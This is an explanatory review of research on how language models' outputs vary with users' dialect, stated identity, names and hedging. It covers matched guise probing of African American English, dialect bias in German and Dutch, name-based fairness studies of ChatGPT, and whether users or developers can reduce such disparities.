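# Whether user self-presentation can change demographic-linked differences in language model outputs

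## How a user's identity reaches a language model, and what a user can change

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to follow the text it has received. People ask chatbots built on these models about health, pay, law and work, and researchers have found that the answers can vary with signs of who is asking, such as a name, a stated race or gender, a dialect or a habit of hedging. A demographic-linked difference is a systematic variation in responses to the same task that follows signs of the user's social group. Users control some of those signs, and experiments have begun to show whether users can change the answers by presenting themselves differently or whether the people who build the models have to correct the differences.

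Take a question about a symptom, adapted from a prompt that Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, put to three models. A user could write it in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and institutions treat as the norm, or in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. The user could also hedge, or mention an identity:

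- Plain SAE: "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days. Should I see a doctor?"
- AAE: "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days. Should I see a doctor?"
- Hedged SAE: "Sorry, this may be nothing, but I think I might have had some unexplained weight loss, maybe for two days. Should I see a doctor?"
- SAE with a stated identity: "I am a Black woman. I have had unexplained weight loss for two days. Should I see a doctor?"

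An explicit cue states the user's identity directly, as in "I am a Black woman." An implicit cue is a sign from which someone could infer an identity the user never stated, such as wording in African American English (AAE), a first name or an earlier conversation. One chat history in Tonneau and colleagues' prompts, for example, was about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. Implicit cues can mislead, because not every Black American speaks AAE and not every AAE speaker is Black.

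Hedging is a feature of register, the way people write in a particular situation. It does not name a group or belong to a dialect, but if one group hedges more often than another, a model that responds to hedging will treat the groups differently, even if it infers nothing about who they are. A user's self-presentation is everything they reveal about themselves in these ways, on purpose or not.

### From wording to answer

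The software cuts a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and at each layer it recomputes the numbers for every token, drawing on the tokens that came before. Researchers call these new numbers activations. The model uses the activations at the last position to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again.

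Changing "have" to "done" in the weight-loss question changes the activations for every token after it, including "doctor", because the model has no step that separates the medical content from the wording. Many of these changes presumably fade before they affect the answer, but some do not. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) built pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained hints such as slang or a cultural reference, the other was neutral, and both ended with a request for five movies. They tested 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five fairly small open models. Where the hints changed the recommendations, larger changes in activations tended to accompany larger changes in the movie list, with correlations as high as 0.87. Both the hints associated with Black users and those associated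 with children shifted the recommendations of all five models, while those associated with White users produced no significant shift in any of them.

A model learns such links because of how it is trained. It predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts it after each error. It therefore retains whatever improves its predictions, including information about the writer. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, each on the works of a single author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. A chatbot's model trains on text by a vast number of writers, and the same pressure to predict well should favor inferring from the first few lines what sort of person is writing.

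A link between writing style and a demographic trait can hold on average but be wrong for a particular person. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that formal writing and older authors often go together in ordinary text. A teenager who writes formally is therefore easy to misjudge.

Next, in post-training, developers show the model example answers and reward the outputs that people prefer, often using a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Post-training shapes when the chatbot refuses, how warm it sounds and how it handles a mention of race, but it does not necessarily remove the older associations. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which models trained on human feedback described African Americans favorably when a prompt named their race, yet still made negative judgments when only dialect implied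 it.

### What users control

A user can state their identity, withhold it, or change how they write. Stating it is the most deliberate option, although a chatbot with a memory feature may also use a name or description from an earlier conversation.

Users can easily delete a statement like "I am a Black woman", but they have to recognize other clues to their identity before they can remove them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 US participants short texts from which a language model could infer one personal attribute, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying the attribute. When they were then told what it was and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, only 28% of the rewrites succeeded. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but the least effective, while making the text vaguer or more abstract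 worked better. The texts were synthetic online comments, so the success rate may differ for chatbot requests. Participants were also told which attribute to hide, an advantage ordinary users don't have.

Changing one's style falls somewhere in between. Sociolinguists associate a dialect with a group of speakers and a register with a situation, and Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in *Dialects and Style*, stress that "there are no single-style speakers". They describe a study of an African American teenager, given the pseudonym Foxy Boston, whom researchers interviewed several times between 1986 and 1992. She generally used more AAE features with African American interviewers than with a European American one. In one interview with the African American pair, however, she used some of these features less. She was attending a mostly European American high school at the time and had recently been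 through programs that promoted standard English as a way to get ahead. Her style was shaped by people outside the interview as well as by her listeners.

In interviews that William Labov designed in New York in the 1960s, speakers used more standard forms when the tasks drew more attention to their speech. Later researchers have disputed whether attention explains style in general, since people also perform their dialects self-consciously, but the pattern suggests a limit on how much users can be expected to adjust their language. A user worried about losing weight is probably thinking about that rather than about verb forms. Dialect and register are also hard to separate here, since Wolfram and Schilling note that an AAE speaker who becomes more formal may feel that both are changing.

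The shift also burdens some users. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) cites research in which AAE speakers often had to adapt their speech for language technology and felt frustrated and alienated. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reports interviews about speech recognition in four US communities, in which African American and Native American speakers were the most aware of this burden. Typing to a chatbot differs from talking to a system that misrecognizes speech, but advice to "just write in standard English" still creates work for some users that others never have to do.

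### Which differences are harms

To measure any of this, researchers use counterfactual pairs: two prompts that ask for the same thing and differ only in the cue under test. The weight-loss question in SAE and in AAE makes one such pair. If Y is some measured feature of the answer, the demographic-linked difference between cues A and B is

D = average over many requests of [Y(request with cue A) − Y(request with cue B)]

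Averaging over many requests matters because a single pair of responses may differ by chance. Comparing responses with and without a cue shows the cue's effect, and comparing responses to different groups' cues shows the disparity between those groups.

Y can stand for accuracy, refusal, recommendations, tone or style. For the weight-loss question, a difference in accuracy means that one user gets worse medical advice, and a difference in refusal means that one gets no advice. Recommendations differ when the model tells one user to "go today" and another to "wait a week". Tone covers warmth, condescension or hostility, while style includes reading level and whether the reply is in AAE. These outcomes need not change together. Haq and Saldías scored refusal, closeness to a reference text and negativity separately because a model that refuses a group less often may also expose it to more hostile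 content.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested how rewriting patient cases affects five models' accuracy and recommendations in medical triage. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the tone colorful, or made it uncertain with hedges, then asked the models whether the patient should stay home, see a clinician or have a test. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict on 91.7% of the original cases, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians, but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the tone was colorful. Some rewrites might have changed the medical facts, since "I think I might have" is weaker evidence of a symptom than "I have". The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o still lost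 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed on these cases, but the models' losses are more informative because selecting cases with stable verdicts almost guarantees stable physician accuracy.

Whether a difference between groups is a harm depends largely on whether the right answer should vary with the group. Tonneau and colleagues limited their medical prompts to cases where race and gender have no bearing on whether to seek care, so they could count any gap between groups as bias. In other cases, identical treatment would be a mistake. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies only to men. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that any difference between groups is a fault. They also separate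 descriptive questions, which facts can settle, from normative ones, which require a judgment about which values apply. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) gives a normative example in which an effort to recruit more members of a social group may be justified for college teachers, where some groups are underrepresented, but not for sewing machine operators, where representation is fairly balanced.

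A clearly unfair difference can cause more than one kind of harm. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus gave lower-quality replies to prompts in minoritized English dialects. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays people. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) locate this harm in the real-world effects of a system's words. A correct answer in a patronizing tone could cause representational harm without quality-of-service harm.

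### Personalization or stereotype

Recommendations are the hardest case, because often no single answer is right and the user may want identity to count. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025) tested how well personalization, which means adapting an answer to the user, can be distinguished from stereotyping. They generated about 120,000 requests from templates and sent them to seven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In some requests, a high school senior with given grades and test scores asked for five colleges. In others, a new graduate with a given budget asked for five neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Each request either gave no sign of the user's race or signalled it through dialect features, through something associated with that race, such as a sport, club or hobby, or through the sentence "Keep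 in mind that I am" followed by a race.

The outcome was the mean share: for each recommended place, the percentage of its people who belong to the user's race, averaged over the list. These are GPT-4o's results for neighborhoods:

| User's race | No cue | Dialect | Associated entity | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2% | 38.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Black | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
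| Hispanic | 35.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 15.2% |

Users who said they were Black got neighborhoods with nearly three times the share of Black residents as users who gave no cue. Mentioning an activity associated with being Black had a smaller but clear effect. Dialect had almost no effect on this measure in this model or in most of the others, though the templates allowed only a few grammatical changes.

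The large effect of stated race came from prompts that asked the model to "keep in mind" the user's race. That is a request to use the information, so the experiment does not show what a bare statement of race would do. The experiment may also overstate the effect of everyday hints, because the researchers drew the associated entities from each model's own list of the things it most stereotypically associated with each group.

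Even with both cautions, the ambiguity remains. A Black student may well want to hear about historically Black colleges, and a list without them would serve that student worse. Another student, who mentions volunteering for an organization in Black communities, may not want them but could receive the same list. Whether the list is good service or a stereotype depends on what the student wanted, which the list doesn't show. Asking the chatbot doesn't settle the question either. Kantharuban and colleagues followed up by asking, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" Even where GPT-4o answered no to Black users, the neighborhoods it recommended averaged 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% with no cue.

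The benchmark *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) suggests that models rely on group stereotypes when they should use what they can learn about the individual user. Frontier models had to infer users' preferences from hints in past conversations. They succeeded 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype and 33.0% of the time when it contradicted one.

In Kantharuban and colleagues' results, White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, so withholding identity produced recommendations close to those for White users rather than neutral ones. This may partly reflect who lives in American cities and attends American universities. Still, a Black user who wants advice suited to a Black user has to disclose something that a White user can leave out.

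### Changing an output and removing a disparity

Suppose a chatbot recommends a doctor's visit to 90 of every 100 people who describe a symptom in SAE and to 80 of every 100 who describe the same symptom in AAE. An AAE speaker who switches to SAE may get the higher rate, but the next person who writes in AAE still gets the lower one. If the company then tells its chatbot to send fewer people to the doctor and the rates fall to 70 and 60, many answers change but the gap is still 10 points. Similarly, in Labov's New York data, speakers of every social class used fewer stigmatized pronunciations as they became more formal, but the differences between the classes mostly persisted at each level of formality. Researchers therefore need to test the effect of a change in presentation separately from a change in the disparity.

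A remedy can act in three places. Users can change their self-presentation, with the limits and drawbacks already described. Someone can also change the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction to ignore race or by rewriting every request in plain SAE. This prompt-side remedy can relieve users of the work, but it leaves the model's learned associations in place and depends on the model following the instruction or on the rewrite preserving what the user meant.

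Upstream debiasing changes the model itself, through its training data, training objectives or internal representations. It could help people who never learn that a problem exists. But it has the same difficulty as the recommendation experiments, because a developer who removes every trace of group identity removes personalization that users want along with the stereotypes.

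## Models judge speakers of African American English by their dialect

The finding that models describe African Americans favorably but judge AAE speakers negatively comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers tested twelve versions of five language models: GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which predate chatbots, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. All five models are now old, but later studies of dialect mostly reuse the paper's method or test its conclusions.

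### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long used a method called the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. Hofmann and colleagues put a language model in the place of the listeners and tweets in the place of the recordings. They called the result matched guise probing, and it works like this:

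1. Take a tweet in AAE and a translation of it into SAE. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and gives the reason as "cus they be feelin too real". The SAE version has "I am" for "I be" and "because they feel" for "cus they be feelin".
2. Insert each version into the same unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be". The sentence doesn't mention race.
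3. Read off the probability that the model gives to each of 37 adjectives, such as "lazy" or "brilliant", as the next word.
4. Compare the two probabilities for each adjective, and average over all the pairs of tweets.

The association score for an adjective x is

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x after the AAE version) / P(x after the SAE version)]

For example, suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.6% after the AAE version of the dream tweet and 0.4% after the SAE version. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. If "lazy" is equally likely after both versions of a second tweet, the logarithm for that pair is 0, and the score, which is the average over the two pairs, is about 0.20. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. Common adjectives don't score higher just for being common,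 because each adjective is compared only with itself. The score is the demographic-linked difference D from the previous section, with the logarithm of the adjective's probability as Y.

The researchers used 2,019 matched pairs of tweets. They worded the unfinished sentence in nine ways because small changes in wording can shift a model's predictions. They also repeated the test with unrelated AAE and SAE tweets. The matched pairs isolate the effect of dialect better, but the unrelated tweets are more realistic because people who write differently also tend to write about different things. The main results combine both versions.

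### What the models associated with the dialect

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans picked the five adjectives they thought best described a group. The studies took place in 1933, 1951 and 1969, with a follow-up in 2012. For comparison, Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models sentences that named a race, such as "A person who is black tends to be". They call the associations that follow a named race overt stereotypes and those that follow dialect alone covert stereotypes. "Covert" describes the cue in the prompt and doesn't imply that the model is hiding anything.

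| Source | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Americans asked about African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans asked about African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, tweets in AAE | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-3.5 showed the same split, with "brilliant" first in its overt list and "lazy" first in its covert one. Every model's covert list was less favorable than the 1933 human list, and every model except GPT-2 had an overt list more favorable than any of the human lists.

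The paper describes the covert stereotypes as more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. This comparison is loose because people in the Princeton studies responded to the name of a group, not to sentences in AAE. They could also choose "musical" or "religious" without comparing African Americans to anyone, while the score q measures only differences between AAE and SAE. The contrast between a single model's two lists is more reliable because the model, adjectives and score are the same for both.

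Hofmann and colleagues next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The jobs that the models associated least with AAE mostly require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, while those they associated most with AAE included cook, soldier and guard. Across the models, the association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. But the evidence is weak for the models that most resembled chatbots. The association was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, and the researchers couldn't test GPT-4 because OpenAI only released the probabilities of its five most likely next words.

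The last experiments simulated trials. In one, the prompt said that a person was accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and left the model to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In the other, the person had committed first-degree murder and the choice was between "life" and "death". The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), breaks the results down by model:

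| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

A few of the small models showed the opposite pattern. The smaller RoBERTa, for example, sentenced more SAE speakers than AAE speakers to death. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so the gap should have been zero. The percentages don't predict what a model would do with a real case file, because a model that had evidence such as witness statements might give dialect less weight.

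### Model size and human feedback

The researchers then tested whether two ordinary ways of improving a model would reduce the prejudice. They measured stereotype strength as the average q of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus that of the remaining adjectives, so zero means no tilt toward the stereotype. GPT-3.5's covert score of 0.187 means, with natural logarithms, that switching to AAE raised the odds of a stereotyped adjective relative to the others by about 20%.

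Larger models predicted AAE text better, but they weren't less prejudiced against its speakers. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa. Overt stereotypes tended to weaken with size. The data support the claim that scale doesn't reduce prejudice against the dialect, but not Hofmann and colleagues' stronger conclusion that scale increases it. GPT-2 barely changed (0.087 in the smallest version, 0.089 in the largest), and the largest size class contained only GPT-3.5, which had also been trained with human feedback.

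To test the effect of training on human feedback, they compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the top overt adjectives rose from −0.221 to 1.047. (The *Nature* version omits the minus sign from the first figure, but the preprint's negative value fits the reported test statistic better.) The favorability of the top covert adjectives moved only from −1.146 to −1.029, and covert stereotype strength went from 0.153 to 0.187. Neither change was statistically significant.

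The paper's abstract correctly says that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but the gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved. The experiment gives no good evidence that the covert stereotypes got worse. It also doesn't rule out a moderate change in them in either direction, because it compared only one pair of models on nine prompts, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

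Hofmann and colleagues suggest an explanation. People know that overt racism exists, so developers filter it from training text and penalize it in post-training, but the common human feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE alike. Some of that feedback may even teach models to favor SAE, since *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models often score AAE text below its SAE equivalent.

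### Dialect or just unusual text

The models may have been reacting to something other than an African American dialect. AAE tweets are informal and can look like standard English with mistakes, and AAE is rarer in training data than SAE. The translations also changed more than the grammar. In one pair, the translator turned "finna", which means "about to", into "finally". In another, the AAE tweet contains a form of the n-word and the SAE version has "guy". If informality or error explained the results, a White user who types carelessly would get much the same treatment.

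The preprint reports several controls. In one, the researchers damaged the SAE tweets by randomly altering about a quarter of the words. In another they used short stories in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. They also tested single expressions, including "fixin to", a Southern relative of "finna". The figures below are stereotype strengths, averaged over GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5:

| Comparison | AAE | Control |
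|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets and SAE tweets with random errors | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Stories in AAE and in Appalachian English | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Stories in AAE and in Indian English | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| "finna" and "fixin to" | 0.070 | 0.033 |

Rarity is the easiest explanation to reject, because the damaged tweets were much harder for the models to predict than the AAE tweets but evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly. Errors are harder to rule out as an explanation, because half is still a large effect. Hofmann and colleagues reply that random damage sometimes imitates AAE, for instance by deleting "is" or the last letter of "going". They also invented a mistake that AAE doesn't have, "he am going", and it did not evoke the stereotypes (−0.005). Habitual "be", as in "she be drinking", scored 0.111, the highest of the eight AAE features they tested individually.

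The controls do not fully rule out informality as an explanation, because none of them used ordinary casual SAE, such as a White teenager's text to a friend. The unrelated tweets provide a partial check, since the SAE tweets in that set include swearing and "lol". In that set, the models still sentenced AAE writers to death more often than SAE writers (28.4% of cases against 19.9%) and convicted them more often (70.9% against 68.2%). But those tweets also differed in topic, and the conviction gap of 2.7 points was much smaller than the 8.5 points in the matched pairs.

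The controls in the table also left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback. The one relevant result for GPT-3.5 is that sentences with at least three AAE features evoked stronger stereotypes (0.174) than sentences with one (0.072). There is therefore fairly good evidence that the older models reacted to AAE in particular, but the same conclusion about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly depends on assuming that they behave like the older models.

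The harm to AAE speakers is similar whether a model marks down informality or the dialect itself. If the model marks down informality, they could write more formally and keep the dialect's grammar, but if it marks down the dialect, only giving up that grammar would help.

### Replies to people who write in a dialect

Matched guise probing asks a model to describe the author of a text, but most people who write to a chatbot want an answer, and a model with harsh associations might still answer politely. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected informal messages in ten varieties of English, about 50 for each, and had GPT-3.5 reply to them. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were rated on average 19% more stereotyping,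 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending, and showed 9% worse comprehension of the message.

AAE was a partial exception. Raters found replies to it no more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties and among the least demeaning of the eight, but more condescending and less natural. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI had worked on AAE in particular, but they have no evidence that it did. Another possibility is that covert associations affect a model's choice of an adjective or a verdict but mostly don't affect a friendly reply to a letter. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because each variety had its own raters, who may have had different standards, and the messages came from different sources: tweets for AAE, Reddit posts for SAE, and letters for several of the others.

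Fleisig and colleagues also counted how many distinctive features of the user's variety reappeared in the reply. GPT-3.5 kept 78% of the SAE features and 3% of the AAE ones. Telling the model to match the user's style increased stereotyping by 9% and reduced comprehension by 6% across all the varieties. GPT-4's imitative replies showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but were 18% more stereotyping. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text models wrote in AAE kept stereotyped content about Black people's upbringing but was more positive in tone than text by human AAE writers, so a filter for hostile language would miss the stereotypes.

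### German and Dutch varieties

In the US it is hard to separate a reaction to dialect from a reaction to race. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, on ten models, the newest of which was GPT-5 Mini. They paired 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in dialect with standard German translations that a native speaker had checked. The model received both passages in a pair, one attributed to Writer A and the other to Writer B, and assigned adjectives to the two writers. In a second task it made decisions such as which writer should visit the psychiatry stall at a career fair and which should visit the farm work stall.

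A score of 1 means that every answer followed the stereotype, and 0 means that the answers leaned neither way. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 with the adjectives and 0.91 with the decisions; the second score means it made the stereotyped decision about 95% of the time. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the decision task with dialect passages, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

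A casual register can't explain this study's result, because encyclopedia articles are not casual writing. Errors alone don't seem to explain it either, since standard German with random errors in half its words drew less bias than real dialect on every trait except friendliness. But the scores exaggerate the size of the effect. The model had to choose between two writers, so a slight but consistent lean is enough to produce the maximum bias score. Showing the texts together also strengthens the bias, as *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports for AAE.

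Bui and colleagues' most surprising result is that models usually showed more bias when a prompt named the dialect than when it included text written in it. The prompts that named the dialect left out the passages and said that one writer used standard German and the other a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues' results would suggest less bias with such explicit cues. In the decision task, bias differed significantly between naming and using the dialect in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced the larger bias in 88% of those 52.

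The two findings are compatible if the results depend on which labels developers have trained their models to handle carefully. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, which companies do train for, while Bui and colleagues named a dialect, which they say safety work largely overlooks. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it fits both findings better than a general rule that explicit cues are safe and implicit ones are dangerous.

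*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines an urban youth variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. The 83 human participants associated Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, both in a reaction-time test and when asked directly. Language models made the same association in comparable tasks, and larger and newer models made it more strongly in the word-association task. The association is accurate, since Straattaal did develop among migrants, but it becomes a prejudice when a model treats the writer differently because of it.

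Oldenhof and colleagues also warn about the word "implicit". In psychology, an implicit attitude arises automatically, before a person has had time to reflect. In research on language models, the word usually means only that the researcher measured the association indirectly. The same caution applies to "covert".

### Newer models, and names compared with dialect

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on recent models. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts. In one experiment, he put names typical of different ethnic groups into otherwise identical biographies. In the other, he wrote introductions and messages in both SAE and AAE.

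All 19 models judged people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. With the introductions, all 19 judged AAE writers hireable less often than SAE writers, by 30.5 points on average. Sixteen of the 19 also rated AAE writers as less intelligent. Törnberg suggests that post-training has overcorrected for names, because discrimination by name is easy to notice and journalists and researchers often test for it. The correction also looks narrow, since 18 of the 19 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

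The opposite signs of these two hiring gaps matter more than their sizes, which aren't comparable because a first name is a single word, while the AAE introductions differ from the SAE ones throughout. The dialect experiment is also small, with 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of messages, all constructed for the study, and it again lacks a casual SAE comparison. Some of the features, such as "ain't" and "-in'" endings, are common in many kinds of casual English, so the largest gap, 77 points on whether the tone was professional, may be due in large part to register. Register is a less plausible explanation for the models judging AAE speakers to be less intelligent.

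Other work suggests that the favorable treatment of named groups comes from post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that models favor Black candidates in hiring decisions, and that this preference is weak before post-training and stronger after it.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner before-and-after comparison than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 allow, using Llama 3 70B, which Meta released both with and without post-training. Asked directly whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the model agreed 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% after. When the model had to pair "black" and "white" with such words, the share of pairings that went against "black" rose from 64.1% before post-training to 91.4% after, where 50% would be neutral. With names such as DeShawn and Jake in place of the colors,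 the share was only 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues argue that the trained model interprets "black" as a color in the pairing task, so it doesn't apply what it learned about race. That could equally mean that the task measures the negative connotations of a color word and has little to do with Black people. Adding a prefix that made it clear the words referred to colors barely changed the result, at 93.6%. The study also did not test dialect. It supports the general idea that the effects of post-training are tied to the wordings developers train on, and that post-training may miss other wordings or even worsen responses to them.

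### What this means for the person writing

If that idea is right, an AAE speaker can learn very little from a model's good answer to "What are Black people like?" about how it will rate a paragraph they have written. An audit that swaps names on résumés also doesn't measure how the model responds to dialect, and on Törnberg's figures it would have found a small advantage for Black applicants.

The matched pairs suggest that a writer can change the outcome by changing dialect. Models assigned better jobs to the writers of the SAE versions and convicted them less often, though the content was roughly the same. Switching dialect does not reduce the gap in how the models treat the two dialects.

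Writers also need to know that a model is reading before they can adapt their language to it. In Hofmann's, Bui's and Törnberg's experiments, the user gave the model someone else's text and asked about its author, as an employer might with a cover letter or a social media post. Someone who wrote an old tweet can't rewrite it for a reader they never expected. Chatbot users do know they are writing to a model, and Fleisig and colleagues, who studied the replies such users get, found milder problems for AAE than the other experiments would suggest.

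## Stating an identity compared with writing in a dialect

A chatbot can have information about its user that isn't in the current message. The user may have typed it into a settings page or mentioned it weeks ago, and the software adds it to each new request. The most common item is probably a first name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's own models, reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. Users also reveal their names when they paste in a résumé or sign a message.

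Haq and Saldías directly compared stating a race with writing in a dialect. They concluded that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. The separate effects of names, which only hint at a group, and biographies, which can state one outright, help in judging that conclusion.

### First names

Eloundou and colleagues define first-person fairness as fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Most earlier work studied fairness toward people being judged with a model's help, such as loan applicants. To test first-person fairness, the researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had the models answer each one again with different names stored for the user. One public example, "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", could be about electrical and computer engineering or early childhood education. When the stored name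 was Anthony, 95% of the answers were about engineering, while the answers for Ashley were split almost evenly between the two subjects.

GPT-4o then rated pairs of answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. It had to decide whether giving these answers to a woman and a man would amount to a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. The researchers hid which answer belonged to which name, because GPT-4o otherwise called almost any difference harmful, even after they swapped the labels. Some pairs fit a stereotype by luck, so the score for a request is

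h = P(the pair fits the stereotype) − P(the pair reverses it)

Suppose the rater counts a pair of responses as harmful whenever the woman gets education projects and the man gets engineering ones. If Ashley gets education half the time and Anthony gets engineering 95% of the time, 47.5% of pairs fit the stereotype (0.50 × 0.95) and 2.5% reverse it (0.50 × 0.05), so the difference, h, is 45%. If the name made no difference, the two percentages would be equal and h would be zero.

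Few requests score nearly that high. The researchers sorted chats into 66 common tasks in nine domains, and GPT-4o-mini's average score for gender was a fraction of 1% in every domain. Story writing had the worst score of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 had the worst of the six models. In a random sample of 100,000 chats, GPT-4o-mini's answers showed no significant difference in rated quality, including accuracy, between men's and women's names or between names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. Style varied slightly more. GPT-4o rated the answers to women's names as simpler, more light-hearted or less technical in 52 to 55% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. However, human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features like simple language.

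The results for race are less certain than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating, but the correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

Eloundou and colleagues attribute much of the good result to post-training. For 19 kinds of request, they compared four models with versions saved before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. A line fitted to the scores before and after this stage had a slope of 0.21, so a kind of request that scored 2% before it would score about 0.4% after it. For example, when asked "What is 44:4" before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and gave Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After reinforcement learning, it gave both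 of them the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

The researchers note that other fixes made at the same stage may have contributed. It may also have helped that, when the name was in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves, the software told the model that the profile was "not relevant to 99%" of requests. The low scores therefore apply to the model combined with that message.

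Hofmann and colleagues found no comparable improvement for dialect. Name swaps can't test the effect of dialect, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things.

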